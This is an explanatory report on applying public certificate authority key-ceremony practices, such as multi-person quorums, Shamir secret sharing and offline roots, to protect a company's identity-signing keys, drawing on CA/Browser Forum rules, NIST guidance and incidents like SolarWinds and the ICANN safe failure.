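# Public certificate authority key ceremonies as a standard for protecting corporate identity keys

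## Certificate authorities, identity providers and the keys that vouch for others

A certificate authority (CA) is an organisation or system that signs digital certificates, which are electronic documents that tie a name to a cryptographic key. Web browsers rely on public CAs to tell a bank's real website from an impostor's. One stolen CA key could let a thief pose as almost any website. Public CAs therefore create and use their most important keys in key ceremonies, which are scripted, recorded procedures that require several people. They also keep those keys in special hardware disconnected from networks and pay outside auditors to inspect the arrangements.

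Companies depend on keys of similar power internally. When an employee signs in once and then opens email, source code and payroll without another password, those systems usually rely on statements signed by a single key. Anyone who obtains that key can enter the same systems as any employee. Companies tend to handle it far less formally than a public CA handles its own top key. At a frontier AI lab, meaning a company that trains the most capable AI models, these systems include the ones that store the models.

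### Signatures, certificates and chains

A digital signature depends on a pair of keys that a computer generates together. The owner keeps the private key secret and shares the public key. To sign a document, software reduces it to a short fingerprint, called a hash, and uses the private key to compute the signature from the hash. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the document, and changing a single letter makes the check fail. Without the private key, nobody can feasibly compute a signature that passes. The check shows which key made the signature, but not who used the key or whether they were authorized to.

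A public key is a long number that doesn't identify its owner. The CA/Browser Forum's *Baseline Requirements* (2026), the rulebook for public certificate authorities (CAs), define a certificate as a document "that uses a digital signature to bind a public key and an identity". A website's operator shows the CA that it controls the domain, and the CA signs a certificate stating that the public key belongs to that domain. Each time a visitor connects, the site proves that it holds the matching private key.

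*Why your CA is about to have a busy December* (Hurst, 2026) describes the chain of signatures that a browser follows to decide whether to trust a CA. An intermediate, or subordinate, CA signs the site's certificate, a root CA signs the subordinate CA's certificate, and the root certificate ships with the browser. The subordinate CA uses its private key, the issuing key, to sign website certificates every day, while the root CA uses its private key, the root key, mainly to sign the certificates of subordinate CAs.

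The root signs its own certificate, which proves nothing to an outsider, so browsers trust it only because their makers put it on a list. If an issuing key is compromised, the CA can use the root key to revoke the subordinate CA's certificate and certify a new one, but if the root key is compromised, the browser makers have to change the list. Until then, an attacker with either key can do a great deal of harm, because a browser will normally accept a certificate for any domain from any CA on its list. The exception is a subordinate CA whose certificate restricts what it may sign for.

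### Single sign-on

Single sign-on applies the same idea to people and programs inside an organisation. An identity provider (IdP) is the service that signs users in and vouches for them to other applications. Each application is a relying party, a system that accepts a certificate or token because it trusts the key that signed it.

*Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* (Galluzzo and Regenscheid, 2025), draft guidance for US federal agencies and cloud providers, describes the usual sign-in sequence. When an employee opens the payroll application, for example, the application redirects the employee's browser to the identity provider (IdP). The IdP looks up how strict a sign-in payroll requires and asks the employee to sign in that way, perhaps with a password and a tap on a security key. If the employee passes, the IdP writes a short statement, signs it with its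 token-signing key and sends it to payroll through the browser. Payroll checks the signature, applies its own access rules and lets the employee in.

Engineers call the statement a token or an assertion, depending on the protocol; "token" can refer to both. It names the issuer, the user and the application that should accept it. It also gives the time it was issued, the time the user last actually signed in and the only period when applications may accept it. The final guidance, released on 15 September by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2026), recommends that tokens last no more than an hour, as Mascellino reported in *CISA and NIST Issue Guidance to Protect Cloud Identity Tokens* (2026). Programs also carry such tokens, and AI agents increasingly use them to reach company systems and data.

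The payroll system receives only a signed statement that the IdP checked the user's password and security key. Anyone with the token-signing key can therefore get in without either, by forging a token that records a two-factor sign-in by the head of finance three minutes ago. Attackers forged tokens this way in the SolarWinds intrusion, which came to light in December 2020. According to Galluzzo and Regenscheid, the attackers took over administrator accounts with privileged access to Active Directory Federation Services (Microsoft's software for running an IdP on a company's own servers), exposed the signing certificates and produced tokens that bypassed multifactor authentication.

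These forgeries are hard to notice. The IdP has no record of a sign-in because none took place there, and the application has a record of a valid token. Galluzzo and Regenscheid write that in many real cases, the attack could be detected only by monitoring account activity and scrutinizing logs. In Fierce Network's *Identity token management is critical for CSPs in the AI era*, Galluzzo also calls attacks with a compromised signing key "much, much more challenging" to detect and deal with.

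Someone who holds a token-signing key can impersonate any user, but only at applications that accept the key. A faulty check can let the key work at applications that should reject it, as when intruders used a stolen consumer key to read government email. The fields inside the token offer no protection, since the forger fills them in. Checks outside the token can help. An application can require the user's device to prove that it holds its own key, or ask the IdP whether the session exists. Asking the IdP, a form of "stateful" validation, is generally more secure, but it has scaled poorly and does not usually work across organisations, so many systems check only the signature. Microsoft now lists stateful validation among the aims of its internal security programme.

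### A company's identity roots

An identity root is a key whose holder can create credentials that a whole organisation's systems accept as genuine. The token-signing key is an identity root, and so are the keys of an internal CA, which many larger companies run. An employee's password and a single server's private key are not, because stealing either one exposes only one identity. An internal CA has the same hierarchy as a public one, but browsers do not ship with its root certificate, so the company installs it on its own machines. The CA certifies staff, devices and workloads (running programs that call one another with no human present).

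| Identity root | What its holder can forge |
|---|---|
| Token-signing key of the IdP | A sign-in by any user, at any claimed strength, to every application that accepts the key |
| Root key of the internal CA | A new subordinate CA, and through it certificates for staff, devices and workloads |
| Issuing key for staff | A certificate in any employee's name, valid wherever the company admits people by certificate |
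| Issuing key for devices | A company laptop that does not exist, but passes checks meant to admit only managed machines |
| Issuing key for workloads | A false server or program that other programs will send data to or take instructions from |
| Replacement credentials | Nothing directly; the holder installs a key of their own in place of one listed above and forges with that |

The last row stretches the definition, since a replacement credential may be a password or an account that signs nothing, but it still belongs in the list. Applications learn which token-signing key to trust from a file that the IdP publishes, so an administrator who can edit that file can add a key. Other examples are the account that controls the device-management tool (which can install a new trusted root on every laptop), the credentials that restore a backup of a private key, and the owner's login for the cloud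 account in which the IdP runs. A company can keep its token-signing key in excellent hardware and still let anyone with an ordinary administrator's login replace it. The SolarWinds attackers used administrator access. Galluzzo and Regenscheid sensibly recommend an inventory that records each key's purpose, location and expected lifetime, but it will miss accounts like these unless somebody thinks to add them.

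Many companies rent their IdP from a cloud provider, so they may not hold all of their own identity roots. In *NIST and CISA finalize playbook to stop token theft and forgery*, Pogorelec (2026) reports that under the NIST guidance the provider protects the signing keys and issues the tokens, while the customer configures the service, manages access policies and reviews permissions. The customer cannot put the token-signing key through a ceremony because it has no access to it, but it can still decide who holds the administrator accounts that change what the service trusts.

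### Copied, misused or lost

A key can fail its owner in three ways, and a safeguard against one of them may do nothing about the others.

A thief who copies a private key can use it on their own computer at any time without leaving an entry in the owner's logs. Removing the intruder from the network does not stop the forging, which ends only when relying parties stop accepting the key. An attacker can also obtain a key without a break-in if it was poorly generated. According to the Chrome Root Program's *Upcoming change for eMudhra CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store*, a security researcher reported in October 2026 that eMudhra, an Indian public CA, had generated eight subordinate CA key pairs with so little randomness that outsiders could easily work out the private keys.

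Someone may instead misuse the private key without removing it from its hardware. An intruder who controls the server that sends it signing requests can have it sign a falsehood, and so can an insider authorized to send them. The Dutch CA DigiNotar collapsed in 2011 after an intruder made its systems issue false certificates. Shutting the intruder out ends the misuse, but the forged documents remain, and how long they last depends on their type. Those issued through the normal software have normal lifetimes: about an hour for a token under NIST's recommendation, and up to 200 days for a website certificate under the limit in force since March 2026. A certificate for a new subordinate CA is much worse, because it commonly lasts for years and its holder can keep signing.

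A company can also lose a key entirely, because a device fails with no working backup or the people who knew the PINs have left. This doesn't let anyone forge signatures, but it stops the company from signing anything with that key. If an IdP loses its token-signing key, new sign-ins stop until the company creates another key and every application trusts it. Losing an internal root key has slower effects. Existing certificates keep working until they expire, but the company can no longer certify a new subordinate CA or revoke an old one, and it must eventually install a new root on every machine it owns.

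The CA/Browser Forum's rulebook does not separate these cases. It calls a private key compromised if an unauthorised person has learned its value or has had access to it. That definition covers copying, and arguably an intruder's misuse of a key where it is stored. It does not clearly cover an authorised insider who signs something false, and it leaves out loss. The remedies for loss and theft also conflict, because each extra copy of a key makes loss less likely but gives a thief another target. Organisations copy signing keys to several systems so that one failure does not stop all sign-ins, and they keep backups for recovery.

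### Who governs public CAs

The CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary body of CAs and suppliers of browsers and similar software, writes the Baseline Requirements for public CAs and has revised them often since adopting the first version in November 2011. The current text, the CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Baseline Requirements* (2026), is version 2.3.2, dated 3 December 2026. Independent auditors examine CAs under one of two main schemes, WebTrust, which comes from the accounting profession, or the standards of the European body ETSI. The Forum says its rules become mandatory only when software suppliers adopt and enforce them, which browser makers do by choosing which roots to ship. After the eMudhra report, the Chrome team blocked the affected keys that vouched for websites, removed one of the company's roots from its list and, when it found the answers about key handling unconvincing, announced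 restrictions on the other root. Browser makers can also set their own rules. Hurst reports that from 15 March 2027 Chrome plans to reject certificates issued under any public CA that uses a common type of key called P-256, and that about one in four unexpired certificates on the web now comes from such a CA.

None of these rules bind a company's internal keys. The Baseline Requirements exclude enterprises that run a CA for internal purposes only, and Chrome's new rule also exempts private CAs. The NIST guidance does cover token-signing keys, but following it is voluntary. A company that wants to protect its identity roots to the public standard therefore has to decide which practices to adopt, and it cannot adopt them all. A public root key signs only a few times a year, so its owner can gather several people in a locked room each time. An identity provider signs all day, so people cannot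 gather for every signature. However, an internal root key may be used as rarely as a public one, and so may the credentials that replace other keys. The remaining question is which public practices would work for which of these keys, and which of the three harms they would protect against.

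## Key ceremonies and multi-person control

Nobody can tell by examining a key whether someone copied it when it was created. A root certificate can last about 25 years under the current rules, and a thief could use a copy made on the first day for that whole period. A key ceremony therefore needs witnesses and a record that outsiders can check. Public CAs also place the root key under multi-person control, which means that no one person can use, copy or recover it. This makes the key harder to steal but easier to lose, so the ceremony's designers have to decide how much of each risk to accept.

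### What the rules require

Section 6.1.1.1 of the Baseline Requirements governs how a CA creates its own keys. This report summarises the wording in the CA/Browser Forum's *TBR SC104* (2026), the full text for a ballot of September 2026. Version 2.3.2 has since replaced that text, but 6.1.1.1 very probably still reads the same, because the Forum's *Posts by tag Ballot* lists no ballot on website certificates between June and October 2026 with a title about key generation.

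The document uses SHALL for an obligation and SHOULD for a recommendation that a CA may set aside for a good reason. Its strictest rules apply to root keys and to the keys of subordinate CAs that will be run by a company unaffiliated with the root's operator.

| Requirement | Root key, or subordinate key run by an unaffiliated company | Subordinate key run by the root's operator or an affiliate |
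|---|---|---|
| Prepare a key generation script and follow it | SHALL | SHOULD |
| Have a qualified auditor witness the generation, or record a video of all of it | SHALL | SHOULD |
| Obtain the auditor's report on whether the CA followed its ceremony and on the controls that protected the key | SHALL | Not mentioned |
| Work in a physically secured environment | SHALL | SHALL |
| Use people in trusted roles, under multiple-person control and split knowledge | SHALL | SHALL |
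| Generate the key inside a suitable cryptographic module | SHALL | SHALL |
| Log the generation | SHALL | SHALL |
| Maintain controls that give reasonable assurance that the CA followed its documented procedures | SHALL | SHALL |

A trusted role is a position with power over the CA's keys or systems, and the CA must verify the identity and trustworthiness of anyone it engages for such a role. Split knowledge means that each person knows only part of a secret. Under the second row, a CA may record a video instead of having an auditor present, but for a root key the auditor must still write the report.

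The right-hand column covers most of the keys that sign website certificates every day. A compromise of one of these keys would do nearly as much harm as a compromise of a root key, so ease of repair better explains the lighter rule. The root's operator can replace a compromised subordinate CA and must revoke its certificate within seven days of obtaining evidence of the compromise.

Section 5.2.2 allows only people in trusted roles to back up, store or recover a CA's private key. They must do so in a physically secured environment, with at least two people acting together (dual control). Without this rule, one administrator could restore a backup alone, even if five people had witnessed the key's generation. The section does not expressly require a backup. The CA must also log every generation, backup, recovery and destruction of a key. It must keep those records for at least two years after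 it destroys the key or the last certificate for that key ends, whichever comes later.

The Baseline Requirements contain much less detail on using a key than on creating one. The headings for "(n out of m) multi-person control" and for activating private keys have no text under them. The CA/Browser Forum explains that it leaves a heading blank until it decides to write "no stipulation" there. The Requirements call for several people to create a key and at least two to back it up, but these two headings set no number for signing with it. A company that copies the public standard has to decide that number itself.

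### A ceremony in order

On 27 and 28 August 2025, Starfield Technologies, a subsidiary of the domain registrar and CA GoDaddy, created three root keys in Phoenix, Arizona. GoDaddy's *Root Key Generation Ceremony Report* (2025) contains management's account of the ceremony and the opinion of the auditor, Schellman & Company. Starfield used a script written for the ceremony and eleven standing procedures, six of them revised on 29 July, for single tasks such as initialising a device or moving files by USB stick. The report does not give the number of keyholders or the order of the steps.

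ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates the internet's domain names, runs its ceremonies more openly. It publishes each script and streams the event live. *Root KSK Ceremony 40 scheduled for 0000 UTC* (Davies, 2020) links to both. ICANN's key sits at the top of DNSSEC, a system of signatures that computers use to check that the address they receive for a domain name is genuine. ICANN's regular ceremonies use an existing key to sign other keys, whereas Starfield's created new ones, but much of the work is the same.

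Weeks before a key ceremony, the CA writes a script listing every command and its expected result, and assigns the roles. Typically an administrator reads the steps aloud, an operator types them, keyholders bring the smartcards that unlock the signing device, and other people control the safes. A witness follows along on a paper copy, recording the time of each step and any deviation from the script. Dividing the work guards against a dishonest insider, because the person who can open the safe cannot unlock the device inside it. The script makes an unexpected command easy to notice, even for a witness who doesn't understand it.

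That protection is only as good as the script, since a witness who compares the typing with the page will approve a harmful command that appears on both. Schellman reviewed Starfield's scripts against industry practice and also watched the staff carry them out. Honest mistakes can also get through. Let's Encrypt's *2026.05.08 Gen Y Cross-Certified Subordinate CAs missing serverAuth EKU* (2026) concerns certificates that the nonprofit CA used to extend trust from its older roots to newer ones. The certificates lacked a field that the rules now require, and the CA had to revoke and reissue them. Whatever caused that omission, people who follow a script exactly will reproduce any error in it, so it is worth rehearsing with test keys and automatically checking the resulting certificates.

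Vumetric's *DNSSEC Keysigning Ceremony Postponed Because of Locked Safe* (2020) describes how ICANN admits only specific named people to its key-signing ceremony, through several layers of security that include doors with fingerprint and retinal scanners. Public CAs must log entries to and exits from their facilities, which makes it harder for someone to deny later that they were there.

The participants then check the equipment. They open the safes and take out a computer and a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that holds keys and signs with them without releasing them. They compare the serial numbers, and the numbers on the tamper-evident bags, with the records from the previous ceremony. Many operators start the computer from a read-only disc and compare the hash of its software with a value that they published or recorded earlier. These checks are meant to reveal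 whether somebody altered or swapped the equipment while it was unattended. An altered computer could show the participants one certificate and have the HSM sign another, and the keyholders would not notice because they cannot see the data sent between the two devices.

Next, the keyholders insert their cards to activate the HSM, which generates a key pair using its own random number generator. The private key stays inside the HSM, out of reach of malicious software that could copy it from an ordinary computer's memory. The operator receives only the public key and a root certificate. Starfield's procedures also covered generating keys for intermediate CAs, signing their certificates and producing a list of revoked certificates, which would otherwise require bringing out the root again.

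The weakest point of a key ceremony is that witnesses cannot see whether the private key is random. In the common elliptic-curve systems, the private key is a single number, normally enormous, and a computer derives the public key from it. If the number is small, an outsider can try candidates until one yields the public key. At a CA/Browser Forum meeting on 22 October 2026, the chair, Dimitris Zacharopoulos, raised a recent incident involving subordinate CA certificates with such keys, apparently the eMudhra case. Aaron Gable of the Internet Security Research Group said that batch attacks can cover every number up to 2^32, about four billion, in 2^16 operations, about 65,000. The standard validity test does not catch these keys, because a public key derived from a small number is still a valid point on the curve.

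Gable also pointed out that the rules don't require a CA to test its own keys for weaknesses. Section 6.1.1.1 covers how a CA generates its keys, and 6.1.1.3 requires it to reject weak keys from customers, but neither requires it to run the same tests on its own keys. He suggested testing every key before signing a certificate for it, and Zacharopoulos agreed to draft a ballot. A company can adopt this test now with almost no effort. Without it, several honest people could follow a good script exactly and still produce a key that a stranger can guess.

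Once the key exists, the administrator reads out the new certificate's fingerprint, which is a hash of the certificate, while the witnesses compare it with the screen and write it down. This protects against someone replacing the certificate file on its way from the ceremony to browser makers. The Starfield report prints the fingerprint of each root (the one for the Starfield TLS root begins 97366DA0), so a browser maker can compute the fingerprint of the file it received and compare the two.

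A backup protects against losing the key to fire, hardware failure or other accidents, while the earlier steps mainly guard against theft and fraud. Starfield had a procedure for copying the contents of an HSM to a separate backup HSM, and CAs usually keep such a copy at another site. ICANN's facility in Culpeper, Virginia, is a complete replica of its California facility. The only good way to learn whether a backup works is to restore it once before relying on it.

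The participants then deactivate the HSM and put the equipment away. At ICANN, they separate the components, seal them in bags and return them to the safes. Anyone who wants to use the key between ceremonies must therefore open more than one container. Someone could cut open a sealed bag, but the cut would show at the next equipment check.

Finally, everyone signs the annotated script, which includes any departures from the planned steps, and the CA files it with the logs and the video. Schellman's report, dated 18 September 2025, states that the auditor physically observed all the procedures. Schellman also tested the controls over the private keys, the backup copies, and the physical keys, tokens and passwords that give access to them. In its opinion, management's account is fairly stated in all material respects. The value of such an opinion depends partly on the auditor's independence.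 The signed record is also useful inside the company, because an insider who knows that six colleagues will sign an accurate timeline will find it harder to explain away ten minutes of unusual activity.

### Splitting a secret

Key ceremonies depend on a quorum, written "m of n", which means that at least m of the n keyholders must act together. Cutting a secret into pieces is a poor way to create a quorum. If two people each hold half of an eight-digit PIN, either of them can find the rest in at most 10,000 guesses, instead of 100 million. Every piece is also needed, so there can be no spare holder. Adi Shamir published a better method, secret sharing, in 1979.

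Shamir's method hides the secret in a line or curve. Two points determine a straight line, while any number of lines pass through one point. Suppose that the secret is 7 and that any two of three holders should be able to recover it. A computer picks a random slope, here 3, and works modulo 11, which means that it divides each result by 11 and keeps the remainder. The line is f(x) = 7 + 3x mod 11. The secret is its value at x = 0, and each holder receives its value at another point:

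- f(1) = 7 + 3 = 10
- f(2) = 7 + 6 = 13, which leaves 2
- f(3) = 7 + 9 = 16, which leaves 5

From x = 1 to x = 2, the shares of holders 1 and 2 change by 2 − 10 = −8, which equals 3 modulo 11, so the slope is 3. Going back one step from x = 1 to x = 0 gives 10 − 3 = 7. Holders 2 and 3 find a slope of 5 − 2 = 3, and going back two steps from x = 2 gives 2 − 6 = −4, which is also 7 modulo 11. The shares of holders 1 and 3 change by 5 − 10 = −5, or 6 modulo 11, over two steps, so the slope is again 3 and they also get 7.

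Holder 1 alone learns nothing about the secret. If the secret were 0, the slope would have to be 10; if it were 1, the slope would have to be 9, and so on. Each of the eleven possible secrets fits exactly one slope, and since the computer chose the slope at random, all eleven remain equally likely. A faster computer can't narrow them down. Real systems use numbers hundreds of bits long. To require three holders, the computer adds a term in x², because three points determine that kind of curve. In general, a quorum of m needs a polynomial of degree m − 1.

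When a holder leaves, the company can issue new shares by drawing a new random line through the same secret. An old share and a new one will not recover the secret together, but two old shares still will, so the company has to collect and destroy the old set.

The scheme is vulnerable when the holders combine their shares, because the whole secret then exists on one computer, and whoever controls that computer can keep it. Some systems avoid this by having each holder compute a partial result from their own share and combining only the results. Helios, an online voting system, decrypts election tallies this way.

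The smartcards in an HSM ceremony usually split the right to activate the HSM among their holders, while the signing key stays inside it. In Vumetric's description of the ICANN ceremony, for example, participants use their assigned cards to activate the HSM so that its private key can sign. A thief who collects a quorum of such cards still needs the HSM, and a company that has all its cards but no working HSM and no backup has lost its key. In some products, the cards instead hold shares of a key that encrypts the backups. Anyone with a quorum of those cards and one backup file can recover the signing key, so the key's security depends on which kind of card a company has bought and whether it keeps the cards and backups in the same safe.

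### Choosing the quorum

A higher m makes misuse harder and lockout easier. To estimate by how much, suppose that each holder independently has a 5% chance of being corrupted by bribery, threats or trickery, and a 10% chance of being unavailable when the company needs the key. These percentages are invented, so what matters is how the results compare.

With a 3 of 5 quorum, misusing the key requires at least three corrupt holders. There are ten ways to choose three people from five, so the chance that exactly three are corrupt is 10 × 0.05³ × 0.95², or 0.113%. Adding the chances of four and five brings the total to 0.12%. The key is unusable when at least three holders are unavailable, because two or fewer remain. The chance that exactly three are unavailable is 10 × 0.1³ × 0.9², or 0.81%, and including four and five brings the total to 0.86%. The same method gives the other rows.

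| Quorum | Chance that corrupt holders can misuse the key | Chance of a lockout |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 5% | 10% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.73% | 2.8% |
| 3 of 3 | 0.0125% | 27% |
| 2 of 5 | 2.3% | 0.046% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.86% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.0030% | 8.1% |

Requiring every holder to take part is a poor choice for most keys. Moving from 2 of 3 to 3 of 3 cuts the chance of misuse by 0.71 percentage points but raises the chance of a lockout by 24 points, so it is worthwhile only if misuse would do more than about 34 times as much harm as a lockout. Choosing 3 of 3 over 3 of 5 is worthwhile only if misuse would do more than 250 times as much harm. Adding people can reduce both risks, as 3 of 5 is lower than 2 of 3 in both columns. That holds only while the fourth and fifth holders are as trustworthy and careful as the first three, and in a small company they may not be.

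The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), whose members include many of the people who invent these schemes, used a 3-of-3 scheme for its 2025 election. According to the IACR's notice, reproduced in *When your security is too secure* (Gutmann, 2025), three members of the election committee acted as independent trustees, each holding part of the key material needed to decrypt the tally in Helios. The IACR chose this arrangement so that no two trustees could collude to determine the outcome or read individual votes. One trustee then irretrievably lost their private key, which the notice calls "an honest but unfortunate human mistake". Nobody could decrypt the result, and the IACR had to nullify the election (Schneier, 2025, *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*).

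Slashdot's *Cryptographers Cancel Election Results After Losing Decryption Key* (2025) reports that the association will use a 2 of 3 scheme from now on and that the trustee has resigned. In the model, the new quorum makes a lockout about ten times less likely and misuse 58 times more likely, though still under 1%. Any two trustees can now collude, which the notice had praised the old design for preventing. That seems a reasonable trade-off. The 3 of 3 design did keep the ballots secret, and an association can hold another election, but a company that loses an internal root key faces a much longer repair.

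The election key was needed only until the count, but a root key may have to last for decades, during which people change jobs, move house and throw out old cards. Suppose each of five holders has a 5% chance every year of losing a card or leaving without handing it over. If nobody checks for ten years, the chance that fewer than the three cards needed remain is about 32%. If the company counts the cards every year and replaces the missing ones, the chance of a lockout over the ten years falls to about 1.2%. An annual count improves availability more than most changes to m and n, and it needs no new equipment.

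### Failures that strike together

The figures in the table depend heavily on the assumption that each keyholder's risks are independent. But keyholders at one company often work in the same building, report to the same manager and trust the same ceremony computer. If there is also a 0.5% chance of a single event that corrupts all five holders, such as an order from a dishonest executive, the chance of misuse under 3 of 5 rises from 0.12% to 0.62%. A 1% chance of an event that keeps everyone away raises the chance of a lockout from 0.86% to 1.8%. When shared causes dominate like this, recruiting a sixth or seventh colleague from the same office adds very little protection.

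A single fault can stop every keyholder at once, as ICANN found in February 2020. Its 40th root key ceremony was due to begin in El Segundo, California, at 21:00 UTC on 12 February. During routine maintenance the day before, staff found a malfunction that disabled access to one of the safes holding ceremony material, according to ICANN's *Rescheduling Root KSK Ceremony 40* (2020). IANA, the part of ICANN that manages the DNS root, stressed in *Root Key Signing Key ceremony postponed* (2020) that the contents were not at risk and DNSSEC service would continue. A lock had failed, and a larger quorum of keyholders could not have opened it.

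The repair began on Friday 14 February, and ICANN aimed to hold the ceremony at 18:00 UTC on Saturday. Two hours beforehand, Davies wrote in *Update on Root KSK Ceremony 40* that work on the safe was continuing and the ceremony would start late. By 22:10 UTC the safe was open and workers were fitting a new lock, and ICANN set the ceremony for midnight, a little over three days late. The Register (2020) reports that a locksmith had spent two full working days drilling out a government-grade lock.

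Two precautions kept this from becoming a crisis. ICANN could have moved the ceremony to its replica facility in Virginia. A ceremony also normally prepares keys one quarter in advance (Domain Incite, 2020), and on that schedule ICANN would have had about six weeks to spare in February. A company with one safe, one site and a certificate days from expiry would have had neither protection.

ICANN had planned the next ceremony for 23 April 2020 in Virginia, but the pandemic made it unsafe or impossible for keyholders to travel. Without a successful ceremony, DNSSEC validation would have started failing in July. ICANN moved the event to California and limited attendance to the minimum number of staff. Digital Watch's *ICANN announced modified DNS root zone key-signing key ceremony* (2020) reports that four trusted community representatives, the volunteers who normally hold the keys to the safe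 deposit boxes, sent those keys to the staff, who acted in their place. The ceremony was to cover nine months instead of the usual three, so that another would not be needed soon.

This was a sensible response to an emergency, and ICANN's board approved it. But it gave one organisation's staff what four independent people normally hold, and the representatives exist to provide that independence. Because the new keyholders all worked for the same organisation, they could all have turned corrupt together. ICANN limited the danger by announcing the change publicly. A company that improvises such an exception in private, late at night and under pressure to restore service, will probably choose something weaker, and an attacker who knows this can try to cause the emergency. The exception therefore belongs in the script, with its own quorum and witnesses, before anyone needs it.

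## Offline root keys and keys that must stay online

Between ceremonies, a CA normally keeps the equipment that holds its root key switched off, so no one can reach it over the network. An identity provider cannot do the same with its token-signing key without stopping new sign-ins across the company, so the key lacks one of the strongest protections a public root has. Placing an offline root above the token-signing key can make up for this, but in fewer places than one might expect.

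### Three kinds of separation

An offline system is powered off or unplugged, so nothing outside can reach it while it stays that way. An air-gapped system may be running, but it has no connection to anything else. The CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Network and Certificate System Security Requirements* (2025) define "air-gapped" as physically and logically separated, disconnected and isolated from all other systems. A separately networked system has its own cables and switches, but a firewall may still link its network to another.

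| State | Can an intruder reach it over a network? | How does a certificate request get in? |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | Not while it is off | It can't until someone turns the system on |
| Air-gapped | No, even while it is running | Someone carries it in, for example on a USB drive |
| Separately networked | Possibly, if anything links its network to another | By hand or over the network |

These differences matter most on the day of a ceremony. If a root computer spends 364 days a year in a safe but is connected to the office network for the ceremony, an intruder can reach it just when the keyholders have activated the key. A root therefore needs to be offline between ceremonies and air-gapped during them.

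It is not always clear whether equipment counts as offline. The CA/Browser Forum's *Notes of meeting 27-July-2017* (2017) record a discussion of equipment that connects to its host computer through a hub. One participant said that such equipment is on a network, but one that connects to nothing else, and that the CA has to explain this to its auditor. That seems acceptable, since the parts together form one isolated system. A laptop with an active Wi-Fi adapter is worse, even if it never joins a network, because a nearby attacker may be able to exploit flaws in the adapter by radio. Removing the adapter avoids both this risk and the question of whether the laptop counts as offline.

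### What the rules say about root systems

The network rules once came closer to requiring an air gap. Version 1.4 of the CA/Browser Forum's text told CAs to house root systems in a specially protected area and to keep them either offline or "air-gapped from all other networks". This wording did not rule out a root that was usually off but connected to a network when it was on. The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC040* (2021) would have ruled that out by requiring CAs to keep root hardware powered off and, whenever it was on, disconnected from every other system, but the ballot never reached a vote. The working group was still discussing the wording two years later. According to the CA/Browser Forum's *2023-01-03 Minutes of the Network Security Working Group* (2023), few people on the call could think of a situation in which a CA kept its root powered on.

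The next major version, the CA/Browser Forum's *Network and Certificate System Security Requirements* 2.0 (2024), removed the sentence. It required CAs to divide their infrastructure into separate networks but had no network rule specific to roots. The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot NS-008v3* added one in 2025, with the support of all fifteen CAs and all three browser makers that voted. Under version 2.0.5, which contains the new rule and became mandatory on 12 November 2025, root systems must be on physically separate networks from all other CA infrastructure. At least two authorised people must also authenticate, each with their own credentials, before anyone gets physical access to a root system.

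Version 2.0.5 still does not require an air gap. Its definition of CA infrastructure includes root systems "Air-Gapped and otherwise", which implies that a root need not be air-gapped. It also permits remote administration of CA infrastructure on four conditions: the connection must start from a workstation that the CA controls, use a temporary encrypted channel, require multifactor authentication and pass through a controlled device on the CA's network. Because none of these conditions requires a second person, the rules, read literally, appear to let one administrator manage a networked root from another building, although physical access to it would require two people.

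Section 4.3.1.1 of the Baseline Requirements, in the CA/Browser Forum's text of June 2026, also requires an authorised individual to "deliberately issue a direct command" for a root to sign a certificate. A CA therefore cannot connect its root to software that signs requests automatically. The rule does not require a quorum, since one individual is enough. It covers only certificates, so a CA could apparently automate the signing of its root's revocation lists without breaking this rule.

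An air gap makes these weak rules much stronger. If the root can be commanded only in person, the rule that two people must be present to reach the machine also governs every signature. On a networked root, an intruder who takes over an administrator's session can issue the direct command without entering the room. DigiNotar's root server was reachable over its network. Entrust (2026), a company that sells CA software and hardware, writes that organisations ordinarily deploy a root CA offline, with no connection to any network. A company that wants the protection of a public root should follow this practice, even though the rules allow a networked root.

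The rules may change again. According to the CA/Browser Forum's minutes, the working group discussed a proposal in January 2026 that would let CAs run supporting security systems, but not root or issuing CAs, in the cloud after a risk assessment. By February the group was preparing a comprehensive revision, which the Forum expects to become version 3.

### What disconnection costs

An air-gapped computer is harder to maintain than a networked one, which security teams normally scan for known flaws every few months and update over the network. The CA/Browser Forum's Ballot SC040 argued that a quarterly scan of an air-gapped root could do more harm than good, because somebody would have to attach a scanning device to it. It instead proposed a configuration review at least once a year and log checks every quarter or at each use, whichever came less often.

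The computer also needs a way to receive certificate requests and export signed certificates. SC040 would have allowed CAs to export data briefly on an external drive or through a one-way device. A drive that brings in a request can also bring in malware. The Stuxnet worm, which researchers discovered in 2010, spread on USB drives to industrial controllers that had no internet connection. Using a new drive for each ceremony and checking the hash of every file on it reduce this risk but do not remove it.

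Keeping a root key offline protects it from remote theft and misuse. It does not prevent loss, and may increase the risk, because a machine stored offline in a safe cannot send an alert when its battery or disk fails. The owner discovers the failure at the next ceremony, which is a good reason not to hold ceremonies years apart.

### Why a root can stay switched off

Section 6.1.7 of the CA/Browser Forum's Baseline Requirements allows a root key to sign only four kinds of certificate: the root's own, those of subordinate CAs, those for the CA's internal infrastructure, and those used to verify responses from an online service that reports whether a certificate is still valid. A root key may not sign a certificate for a customer's website.

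The root must also sign revocation lists. A revocation list names the certificates that a CA has cancelled before their expiry dates and gives a date by which the next list will appear. A subordinate CA may have issued millions of certificates, and some of their owners lose control of their keys every day. It must therefore publish a new list at least every seven days, or every four days if any of its certificates lacks a link to the online status service. Each list may be valid for at most 10 days. A root has certified only a handful of subordinates, and its lists may be valid for up to 12 months, so a public root that revokes nothing could meet this rule by signing one list a year.

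A root certificate must be valid for between 2,922 and 9,132 days (about 8 to 25 years), so its owner rarely has to replace it.

A root must still be available in an emergency, since the CA has only seven days to revoke a compromised subordinate and must publish a new revocation list within 24 hours of recording the revocation. Keyholders on three continents, or a safe that takes days to open, could use up most of that week, so an owner needs to plan for emergency ceremonies as well as scheduled ones.

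Long-lived revocation lists can also prolong trust in a stolen key, because software often saves a list and keeps using it until its end date. If a company's internal root signs a list for 12 months in January and a thief steals a subordinate's key in February, some machines may go on trusting that key until the following January, even if the company publishes a new list at once. Signing a list every three months, and dating it to last little longer than that, cuts the exposure to about a quarter. This requires four short ceremonies a year, which seems a small burden for an internal root, and lets the company check whether the equipment still works and the keyholders still have their cards.

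### Four signatures against 73 million

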